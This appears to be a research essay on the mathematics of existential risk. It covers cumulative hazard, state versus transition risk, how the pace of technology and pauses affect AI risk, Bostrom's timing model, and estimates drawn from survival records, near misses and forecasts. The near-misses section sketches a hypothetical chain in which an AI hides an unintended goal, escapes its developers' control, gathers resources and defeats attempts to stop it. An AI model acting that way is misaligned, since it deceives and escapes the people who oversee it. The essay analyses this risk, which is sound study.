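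Protection may not have to grow quickly, though. Sandberg and Armstrong imagine copies that face independent risks, with the survivors replacing any copy that is lost. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of destruction per year, a fixed number of copies will eventually all be destroyed in the same year. But if the owner starts with one copy and adds another each time the elapsed time triples, there is about a 74 percent chance that at least one copy will always remain, even though there are only 13 copies after a million years. If the owner adds a copy only each time the elapsed time grows tenfold, that chance is zero.

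The difficulty is the assumption that the risks to each copy are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect dangers that affect all copies alike to dominate in practice. If this shared risk never falls towards zero, more copies can't make indefinite survival possible. For a civilization spread over many settlements, an AI system able to attack all of them would be such a shared risk.

Other species give little reason to expect risk to fall by default. Sandberg cites "van Valen's law", which holds that the extinction rate within a family of species stays roughly constant however long those species have lasted. Fossils of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, suggest that the risk roughly doubles as a species ages from 1 million to 40 million years, but other data on marine plankton hint at a slight fall. A risk that falls towards zero would be unusual in nature, but none of these species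 could study the dangers they faced, so they are weak evidence of what people could achieve.

### Whether "for ever" is a sensible demand

Surviving literally for ever is probably impossible. Sandberg and Armstrong point out that the speed of light limits how fast a civilization can spread, that the expansion of the universe will eventually put distant galaxies out of reach, and that matter itself may one day become too unstable to store information. Even smaller natural disasters would violate the condition if their rate never fell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural existential risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year. They count humanity as surviving if it avoids a catastrophe of its own making, even if a natural one comes later. Doctors simplify similarly when they call a patient cured. The models discussed in *No cure for cure models* assume that some patients will never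 have the event of interest, however long the follow-up, although every patient eventually dies of something.

It is also impossible to check whether the literal demand is met. Whether the sum is finite depends on the endless future, so any record of the past fits both a schedule with a finite sum and one with an infinite sum. For example, a risk that halves each century and a risk of 1 percent divided by the century's number both begin with 1 percent and 0.5 percent. People who had measured the risk perfectly for two centuries would not know which schedule they were on. With a longer record, they still could not rule out a floor too low to have shown up yet.

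Even so, the demand has one advantage over a fixed time span, because nobody can meet it by choosing a short span. A budget of 0.105 in cumulative risk keeps total risk to 10 percent whether the end comes in a thousand years or a trillion, so people can accept that limit without knowing when the stars will die or how long later generations will want to go on.

It makes more sense to keep that limit on cumulative risk and apply it to the longest future that physics might allow. Someone who wanted the limit to hold literally for ever would have to prefer the schedule with a 12 percent chance of survival to the one that still leaves a 79 percent chance after a trillion years, only because the second schedule's chance would fall below 12 percent long after that.

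## Ongoing risks and one-time risks of transition

Whether the hazard rate will keep falling depends largely on the source of the risk. Some dangers last as long as the condition that causes them, so people keep accumulating risk for as long as it persists. Others come from a single change and end once people have made that change safely.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears to have introduced this distinction in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book about AI far more capable than people. A *state risk* accumulates while the world stays in a given condition. A *transition risk*, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a particular change and doesn't depend on how long people wait before or after it.

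EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless people can deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. If the chance of a fatal impact were one in a million a year, the cumulative chance would be about one in 10,000 over a century, and it would keep growing until people could deflect asteroids.

The clearest example of a transition risk is the first superintelligent AI. If starting it up has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity, the risk is the same whether its developers do so in 2030 or 2130. Waiting helps only if people use the time to make the system safer.

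The two kinds of risk add up in cumulative terms:

H = hT + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here h is the yearly hazard rate from ongoing conditions, T is the number of years, and each c is the contribution of one transition. A transition with a 10 percent risk contributes 0.105. At a risk of one in a million a year, asteroids would take about 105,000 years to contribute as much.

According to the EA Forum entry, natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks tend to be transition risks. Since human-made risks make up far more of the total risk, the entry infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new states. Nuclear weapons complicate this inference because they show that a transition can create a state risk. Humanity survived their invention, but the arsenals have been a danger ever since.

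### Which standard fits which risk

If one transition with a 10 percent risk leads to a perfectly safe condition, the total risk is 10 percent over any period that includes the transition, even an endless one. After the transition, the hazard rate is low and will stay low because the source of the risk is gone. The safe-state standard is then enough, since nobody has to predict centuries of further improvement, and the world also meets the falling-risk standard. The same is true after any finite number of transitions, although their risks accumulate. Ten transitions at 2 percent each carry a total risk of about 18 percent.

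A continuing condition calls for the falling-risk standard, because people have to end the condition or keep making it safer. So does an endless series of transitions, because humanity could survive it only if the later transitions became safer quickly enough.

A series of transitions also exposes a weakness in the safe-state standard, because the hazard rate may be close to zero between transitions. If AI companies built a dangerous generation of models, survived it, and then paused for two years before the next, the yearly risk would be low during the pause and, by the safe-state standard, the emergency would be over. For transition risks, the number of dangerous transitions remaining and the danger of each matter more than this year's rate.

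Extrapolating a yearly rate can also make a single transition look much worse than it is. Imagine that developers have a 2 percent chance each year of building the first superintelligent AI, and that building it carries a 10 percent risk. Until they do, the yearly risk is 0.2 percent. Extending that rate over a thousand years gives a total risk of 86 percent. The true total can't exceed 10 percent, because the transition happens only once.

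### One AI transition or many

Of the risks from AI, building the first systems that people could not bring back under control looks most like a one-time risk of transition. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many alignment problems don't arise in weaker systems, so developers have to solve them on "the first critical try". Modern AI development depends on trial and error, and a system able to defeat its developers might not allow a second attempt, but if the first attempt succeeds, this particular danger is over.

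Building a superintelligence safely wouldn't by itself remove some other risks from AI. Misuse is a state risk because it lasts as long as people can get hold of dangerous systems. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions AI that helps more people make biological weapons, swarms of autonomous drones, and damage to political processes, all of which could come from specialised systems before the first superintelligence.

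Each later generation of models could also be a new transition. Methods that control one generation may fail on a more capable one, and developers would find out only by building it. Gan's main scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the danger ends when AI surpasses top human experts. One possible reason Gan gives is that such an AI, if still under control, could help align its successors. The assumption is plausible, but a great deal depends on it. If every generation can make the next one safer than itself, the risks may have a finite sum. If capability grows faster than the ability to control it, developers who succeed with one generation will face another dangerous attempt with the next.

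New developers raise a similar difficulty. If every developer who reached the threshold ran an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk would be 14 percent for three developers and 64 percent for 20. But the risks may not be independent, because a method that worked for the first developer might work for the rest, or the first superintelligence might help governments stop reckless projects. Anyone who treats AI as a single transition is relying on at least one of these reasons for later attempts to be safer.

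AI risk therefore fits the safe-state standard only if the first success also deals with most later risks. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could do much of this by helping people avoid wars and counter new weapons. If it did not, people would survive the transition but still have to keep improving their safety.

### A dangerous century can begin safely

A transition expected later in a century raises the estimate of risk for the whole century without raising the current rate. Philip Trammell makes this point about Ord's estimate of existential risk for this century, which Trammell takes as 20 percent. Most of that risk comes from developments Ord expects later in the century. Trammell guesses that the current rate might be only 1 percent per century, mostly from existing nuclear stockpiles and climate instability rather than current research. If so, stopping all growth would lower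 the current rate from 1 percent to perhaps 0.8 percent per century, not from 20 percent to 1 percent.

This is a good reason not to spread a century's risk evenly over its years. It is a weaker argument against stopping, because a halt would also prevent the dangerous developments still to come. On Trammell's illustrative numbers, a world that froze its technology today would face a risk of 0.8 percent over the next century, compared with 20 percent if development continued. The frozen world would take about 28 centuries to reach 20 percent. If surviving this century made humanity perfectly safe afterwards, stopping would be safer over periods shorter than 28 centuries, and continuing would be safer over longer ones.

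### How speed changes the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask what happens to cumulative risk if technology advances faster. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Technology grows without limit and passes through every level once, so the risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. If v is the speed of progress, the cumulative risk is

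H = ∫ h(A) / v(A) dA

Going through a dangerous stage twice as fast halves the risk from it. If the stage carries a risk of 0.2 percent a year and lasts 50 years, it adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. At double speed it lasts 25 years and adds 0.05. A sudden jump over the whole stage would add none of this risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that a temporary acceleration of progress lowers cumulative risk if that risk was finite to begin with. If it was infinite, catastrophe was already certain, and a temporary acceleration does not change that. If the next stage is more dangerous than the present one, faster progress raises the yearly risk sooner, so people living through the acceleration might think it was making them less safe. But in this model they would have had to go through that stage anyway, and the acceleration shortens their time in it.

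A permanent acceleration can do more, because it can make cumulative risk finite when it would otherwise be infinite. For example, suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent divided by the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to 1 + t, the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t), so cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls toward zero. If technology grows in proportion to (1 + t)², the hazard rate falls as 1/(1 + t)², and cumulative risk is only 0.01.

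Permanent stagnation rules out survival, because the hazard rate never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been much lower then, but people would have to face nuclear standoffs and the dangers of industrialisation and biotechnology again. If such disasters happened often enough, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

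That result concerns whether catastrophe happens, not when. A world whose risk stayed at one in a million a year would have an even chance of surviving about 693,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that stagnation at a primitive level could give civilization an arbitrarily long life expectancy.

The result also relies on every level of technology being dangerous merely because people have reached it. In a second model, the danger comes from developing new technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give as an example the building of an AI with unknown but immediate effects. They let the hazard rate grow with the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), so the risk from each level is proportional to v^ζ / v, or v^(ζ − 1). The value of ζ describes whether several risky experiments are more or less dangerous when people run them at the same time:

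| Value of ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on cumulative risk | Effect of halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | halves | doubles |
| 0.5 | falls by 29 percent | rises by 41 percent |
| 1 | no change | no change |
| 1.5 | rises by 41 percent | falls by 29 percent |
| 2 | doubles | halves |

When ζ is 1, each experiment carries the same risk whatever the pace. The economist Charles Jones assumes this in his "Russian roulette" model of technology, in which six pulls of the trigger are equally dangerous over six days or six years. When ζ is above 1, a faster pace makes each experiment riskier. This might be true of AI if companies trained their next models before they understood the current ones.

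In this second model, complete stagnation is the safest path whenever ζ is above zero, because people never run the remaining experiments. But if people will eventually run every experiment anyway, slowing down may not reduce the total risk, and it increases that risk if ζ is below 1. Proposals to slow AI and proposals to stop it therefore need separate arguments.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on a later version of the paper, goes further than the passages it quotes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner when it concludes that people reduce risk by outrunning it and never by waiting. According to those passages, stagnation can lower transition risk, and faster growth raises it if the hazard rate grows more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the fastest possible growth may not be the safest, but some growth is still safer than none as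 long as there is any state risk.

Slowing technological development can reduce cumulative risk, but slowing it too much can increase the risk again. In a hypothetical example, the state risk is 0.1 percent a year, and the transition risk is 0.4 percent a year at the present speed of development and grows with the square of the speed. The technology now developed in one year then adds 0.5 percent to cumulative risk. At half speed, the same technology takes two years to develop and adds 0.4 percent, half from each source. At quarter speed it adds 0.5 percent again, and at a tenth of the present speed it adds 1.04 percent, almost all of it state risk accumulated over ten years.

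Trammell and Aschenbrenner judge that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and "may easily be high". In the example, it is half the current speed, but it would be above the current speed if the transition risk were smaller. We can't tell from the model which case applies to AI, because nobody has measured ζ or separated the state risk from the transition risk.

### When safeguards do not keep up

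The results for the first model require a perfectly balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard rate speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample is the case in which technology raises the hazard rate as (1 + t)^k and safeguards lower it as 1/(1 + t)². Nobody can change the schedule of the safeguards, so an acceleration raises k and does nothing else. The hazard rate is

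h(t) = (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2) = (1 + t)^(k − 2)

With k = 0.5, the exponent is −1.5, and the cumulative risk is

∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(−1.5) dt = 2

The chance of surviving forever is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. If the technology accelerates so that k = 1.5, the exponent is −0.5 and the cumulative risk up to time t is 2√(1 + t) − 2, which grows without limit. The chance of surviving forever then falls to zero.

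If the safeguards had accelerated as well, the chance of survival would instead have risen to 37 percent, because running the original history at double speed gives a hazard rate of (1 + 2t)^(−1.5) and a cumulative risk of 1.

The hazard rate in this example starts at 1 per unit of time, which is very high. If it starts at 1 percent a year instead, the chances of survival are:

| Period | Original pace | Technology and safeguards both at double speed | Only the technology accelerates |
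|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98.2 percent | 99.1 percent | 83.4 percent |
| 1,000 years | 98.1 percent | 99.0 percent | 54.2 percent |
| 10,000 years | 98.0 percent | 99.0 percent | 13.8 percent |
| For ever | 98.0 percent | 99.0 percent | zero |

The yearly risk starts at the same level and falls towards zero in all three columns.

AI could easily accelerate progress unevenly. If AI systems speed up building more capable models but do much less for safety research, or for legislation and international agreements, the dangers will grow faster than the protection against them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a selective approach, such as supporting vaccine technology while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens, may work better than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also consider a planner who chooses how much to spend on safety as technology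 advances. The planner's response can favour faster growth, but the counterexample doesn't include such a response.

Reversing the example gives an argument for slowing down. If dangerous technology is on the path with k = 1.5, survival is impossible, but moving it to k = 0.5 while work on safeguards continues at the same pace would make survival possible.

### What a pause does

Gan's model of an AI company includes both kinds of risk. Running an AI model of a given capability carries a state hazard, and advancing to a stronger one carries a transition hazard. In the full-speed scenario, which has a 75 percent risk of catastrophe over 18 months, the two hazards each contribute half of the cumulative hazard of 1.386. If the company took twice as long and learned nothing useful in the extra time, the state hazard would double, the transition hazard would stay the same, and the risk of catastrophe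 would rise to 87.5 percent.

A pause in development removes the transition hazard while it lasts, but the company's existing models keep running, so the risk added by waiting depends on how dangerous those models are. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of the 18 months, with safety research continuing at its usual share of the company's computing power. The pause adds only 0.018 to cumulative hazard because the first models are not very dangerous. The knowledge gained cuts the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493.

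The productivity of safety research in this model is only illustrative, so the low risk during the early pause is more informative than the size of the pause's benefit. At the end of the full-speed path, the hazard is 1.20 a month, half of it from running the latest AI model. Pausing then would be too late unless the company also switched that AI model off, because the hazard would still be 0.60 a month at first, and a month at that rate carries a 45 percent risk.

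### Bostrom's case for building superintelligence soon

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains that he once thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. This was in large part because he considered the state risks of the world before advanced AI low compared with the transition risk from AI. The guide adds that the interests of people already alive favour faster progress, because they may die before advanced technology can save them.

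In his 2026 paper, Bostrom develops that second consideration by asking when superintelligence should arrive if only people who now exist count. Ordinary death is a large state risk for them, since about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, which might kill a patient who would otherwise die of the disease.

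In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the risk that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent, but the threshold depends heavily on the medical gains. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be one third.

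When Bostrom lets people choose a date, the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves little if it is very slow. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have the real system to study, advancing very rapidly for weeks or months and then fairly fast for about another year. Many of his scenarios therefore favour reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

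The best launch date depends heavily on whether the aim is to extend the lives of people alive today or to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Suppose launching today carries a 20 percent risk, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's life expectancies, people alive today would live longest on average if developers waited about eight months. For humanity's survival, the best wait is about 29 years if other existential risks amount to 0.1 percent a year. The total risk, including the risk of waiting, would then be about 4 percent instead of 20. The waits differ so much because an average person's yearly risk of dying, 2.5 percent in this model, is 25 times the assumed background risk to humanity.

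In a note with the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done". The published calculation therefore does not show when the acute risk period ends. A policy could be the best one for people now alive and still leave humanity with a large chance of extinction.

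In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to using Bostrom's paper even on behalf of the people it counts, because many of them care about future generations and few would accept a substantial risk of dying soon for a chance of living a thousand years. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. Bostrom models some aversion to gambling with one's life, which makes the best delays longer, but this doesn't settle who may decide to take the gamble.

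### The case for a halt

Those who want a halt think the transition is far too dangerous to attempt with present methods. MIRI says its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. If the danger lies in reaching superintelligence, stopping before that point avoids it, while moving quickly through the earlier stages does not reduce it.

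Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result about stagnation is not a strong objection to this position, because people could still develop other technologies during a halt to advanced AI, such as vaccines and asteroid defences, and find better ways to prevent war. Few supporters of a halt want it to be permanent, either. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI propose a treaty with no end date but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. The AI Futures Project has proposed a shorter delay, which would last until 2040 according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

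The higher the state risk during such a delay, the more the delay must reduce the risk of launching. At 0.1 percent a year, a 14-year delay carries a cumulative risk of about 1.4 percent. If launching today carried a 10 percent risk, the delay would improve humanity's chances as long as it brought that risk below 8.7 percent. If launching today carried a 90 percent risk, a reduction to 89.8 percent would be enough, because humanity would have only a 10 percent chance of surviving an immediate launch and so would have little to lose by waiting.

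A higher state risk could reverse the answer. If existing AI systems, secret projects and other dangers together carried a risk of 1 percent a year, the same delay would carry a 13 percent risk. That would be more dangerous than an immediate launch with a 10 percent risk, even if the delay removed the transition risk completely. If an immediate launch carried a 90 percent risk, the delay would still be worthwhile as long as it reduced the transition risk to below 88.5 percent. Even a perfectly enforced halt would leave humanity exposed to the state risk while it lasted. How long governments could maintain a halt is a separate problem.

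## Estimating today's rate and telling whether it is falling

How long a halt would be worth its dangers depends on today's hazard rate. No existential catastrophe has ever happened, so researchers can't estimate the rate by counting past cases. They have to rely on forecasts, near misses, and humanity's record of survival.

### The record of survival

If the yearly risk has been constant at p, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that still fits the record reasonably well:

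(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the result a 95 percent upper limit because, if the true rate were higher, a clear record that long would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. This doesn't mean the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being lower, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before they looked at the record.

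Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955. Seventy-one years without a nuclear war put an upper limit of about 4.2 percent on the annual risk, which is not very reassuring. Confirming a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year would take about 3,000 uneventful years, and at that rate humanity would have only a 5 percent chance of lasting that long. Confirming Russell's rate of 1 in 100 million would take 300 million years.

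For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the record of human survival is long enough to put a useful limit on the annual risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the 200,000 years or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed to estimate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the annual risk is probably below 1 in 870,000. "Probably" here is slightly looser than the 95 percent limit, which would give 1 in 667,000.

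One objection is that only survivors can look back at a record, so they will find no extinction in it however dangerous the past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that if the danger had been very high, most of the few who survived to study their history would have reached that point unusually early and would see a short record. In their simplest model of this bias, the limits rise by less than a factor of two. The reply fails if scientific thought always takes 200,000 years to develop, since every observer would then see at least that much history, but the researchers consider this implausible.

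None of this carries over to AI. The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since our ancestors faced them, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks for that reason. Two million years without AI contain no information about how dangerous AI is. If AI had added a risk of 1 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, humanity's chance of reaching the present would have been only about 4 percent lower. Taken alone, those four years are compatible with any constant rate up to 53 percent a year. (The 3/n shortcut is too crude for so few years.)

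AI also changes too fast to assume a constant rate. When the rate varies, a clear record limits only its average, so it rules out a cumulative risk above about 3 but not a sharp rise last year. And if most of the danger lies in a system that nobody has built yet, the record so far doesn't test that danger.

### Near misses

Engineers can learn more by looking at accidents that almost happened. They break a disaster into a chain of steps, count how often each of the early steps has occurred, and estimate the rest from similar cases. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000 and so looked like the safest plane. Then a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The first two steps had happened before. Hellman's *Comments on NRC Study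 Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* reports that Concorde's tyres had failed more than 30 times as often as those of other airliners, and that 6 of 57 failures had pierced a fuel tank.

Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimates the yearly risk of a nuclear war that starts with a crisis over Cuba. He counts three events in 50 years that could have set off such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three did, in 1962, which gives a crisis rate of 2 percent a year. He puts the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, so the yearly risk of nuclear use is 0.2 to 1 percent. After accounting for the chance of escalation to full-scale war, he compares the risk to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure a year. That is a 0.02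 to 0.5 percent risk of full-scale war a year, from Cuban crises alone.

The first two steps use historical counts, but the third is mostly opinion, and those involved in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis disagreed about it. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in 100. With one such crisis in 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.5 to 0.76 percent and Bundy's imply 0.015 percent. Hellman gives Bundy's figure little weight because neither man knew that the Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, which Americans learned only 40 years later. Others are less sure how much to infer from the crisis. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* weighs the argument that these incidents were "close calls" against evidence from declassified military assessments.

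Hellman later used a rougher method, which he explains in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), a published exchange with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf. They agree that the risk of nuclear war is unacceptable but disagree about whether anyone needs to estimate it. Hellman argues that 10 percent a year must be too high, since the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of lasting 60 years at that rate. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because the next thousand years would probably bring ten or more crises as serious as the Cuban one. This leaves about 1 percent, give or take a factor of three. The upper end is well supported, but the lower end again depends on how dangerous each crisis is. Fifteen crises have a 79 percent chance of producing at least one war if each has a 10 percent chance of ending in war, but only a 14 percent chance at Bundy's 1 percent. Cerf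 prefers to avoid such figures because people can twist them to support whatever they want.

In *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, Graves uses just two incidents, the Cuban crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983, to estimate an 11 percent chance of nuclear war in 40 years, or about 0.29 percent a year. This is close to the bottom of Hellman's range, but both estimates rely on the Cuban crisis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

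Near misses are more useful than a record of survival for detecting a change in risk. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, writes that the world used to play Russian roulette with nuclear weapons once every fifteen years, and that the war in Ukraine had raised this to once a year. If each round is equally dangerous, the hazard rate has risen fifteenfold. A record of survival would take decades to reveal such a change. It also would not show how unevenly the risk is spread over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years.

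One could draw up a similar chain for AI, in which a system acquires a goal that its developers did not intend, conceals it, escapes their control, gathers resources, and defeats every attempt to stop it. If each step had a 10 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of 1 in 100,000. But a system clever enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the next. If the first step had a 10 percent chance and each later step 50 percent, the chance would be 1 in 160. Developers can look for the early steps in existing systems, but they have no data on the last ones and no equivalent of the subsonic fleet to take data from.

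### Forecasts

Forecasters can at least consider systems that do not exist yet. The most elaborate attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on the various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They debated in teams but mostly failed to change one another's minds. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary, the experts put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, and the superforecasters put it at 1 percent. The gap was widest on AI. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give the median estimates for extinction caused by AI as 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters.

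In late 2023, Grace and her colleagues ran their own, much larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, preprint). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. The version that asked about the next 100 years had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent.

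More recent figures vary just as widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the forecasting site Metaculus, where in March 2026 the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with about 3 points of it from AI. In September 2026 a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years above 10 percent, as Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported. Spreading each total evenly over its period gives these average yearly rates:

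| Forecasters | Event | Total risk | Average yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent | 1 in 20,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3 percent | 1 in 2,600 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | AI causes extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5 percent | 1 in 1,950 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | the same | 14.4 percent | 1 in 640 |
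| Metaculus users, 2026 (mean) | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | about 3 percent | 1 in 2,500 |
| One Anthropic researcher, 2026 | AI kills everyone within 10 years | over 10 percent | over 1 in 95 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. The rates in four of the six rows are already below 1 in 950 a year, the limit for a total risk of 10 percent over a century. The emergency may still not be over for those forecasters, because most of the danger may come later in the period.

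We need forecasts for several dates to learn how a forecaster expects the rate to change. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses the tournament's figures in this way. He asks whether faster science is worth the danger that it will help terrorists engineer viruses, and he models a time of perils as a sudden jump in the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe. His calculation leaves out AI. He finds that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do, but only 20 times as many yearly deaths.

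The general method follows from the survival formula. If forecasters give a total risk of F₁ by one date and F₂ by a later one, the average hazard rate between them is

h = ln[(1 − F₁) / (1 − F₂)] / (years between the dates)

The newest AI forecasts suitable for this come from an expert panel that answered questions between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, it is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. For the last 50 years of the rapid case, the formula gives ln(0.95/0.90)/50, or about 0.11 percent a year. The table applies it to each period, and to the tournament's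 medians for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1 percent of humanity:

| Median forecast | Yearly rate to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 0.03 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Engineered pandemic, domain experts | 0.15 percent | 0.36 percent | 0.05 percent |
| AI catastrophe, experts, slow progress | 0.02 percent | 0.05 percent | 0.02 percent |
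| AI catastrophe, experts, rapid progress | 0.22 percent | 0.21 percent | 0.11 percent |

The domain experts' forecast for pandemics looks like a time of perils, with a rate that more than doubles and then falls by a factor of seven. The AI experts' rapid case doesn't fit that pattern, because its rate only halves and is still about 1 in 925 a year after 2050. These forecasts are for catastrophes that most people would survive, and they can't be converted into extinction risks by multiplying by a fixed fraction. Clancy's two ratios, 20 and 140, show that people who disagree moderately about mass deaths can disagree much more about extinction.

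The 2023 survey also contains a hint that researchers expect the yearly risk from AI to fall. One version of the question had no deadline, so anyone who expected a constant yearly risk should have answered 100 percent. The mean answer was 16.2 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for the version about the next 100 years. Taken literally, this implies a total risk of only about 2 percent for all the time after the first century. But different people answered the two versions, and probably few of them were thinking about the very distant future.

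### How much the forecasts are worth

Some of the answers in that survey are inconsistent. The median was 10 percent for extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5 percent for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, which includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues mention a larger inconsistency in related research, where college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of unlikely events. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of around 50 percent on nearly the same question among people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.

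One good way to choose between forecasters is to check who has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the first 38 tournament questions with known answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6 percent, but AI did reach that level by then. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relation to beliefs about existential risk. The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress are a reason to give less weight to their low figure for AI risk, but they don't show that the experts' figure is right, because someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that people will keep it under control.

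Forecasts therefore can't settle whether the present rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000, but they make it hard to defend great confidence in either figure.

### When the estimate falls but the danger does not

As in Ord's example of a constant but unknown rate, survival alone can lower an estimate of risk. Suppose people think the rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. Their average estimate is 0.505 percent. After 200 years of survival, they should think the higher rate less likely, because a world with that rate had only a 13 percent chance of lasting so long, compared with 98 percent at the lower rate. The probability of the higher rate is now

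0.134 / (0.134 + 0.980) = 12 percent

and the average estimate is 0.12 × 1 percent + 0.88 × 0.01 percent, or about 0.13 percent a year. It has fallen by three quarters, although there is still a 12 percent chance that the rate is 1 percent a year.

| Years survived | Probability that the rate is 1 percent | Average estimate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 0.505 percent |
| 50 | 38 percent | 0.38 percent |
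| 100 | 27 percent | 0.28 percent |
| 200 | 12 percent | 0.13 percent |
| 500 | 0.7 percent | 0.017 percent |

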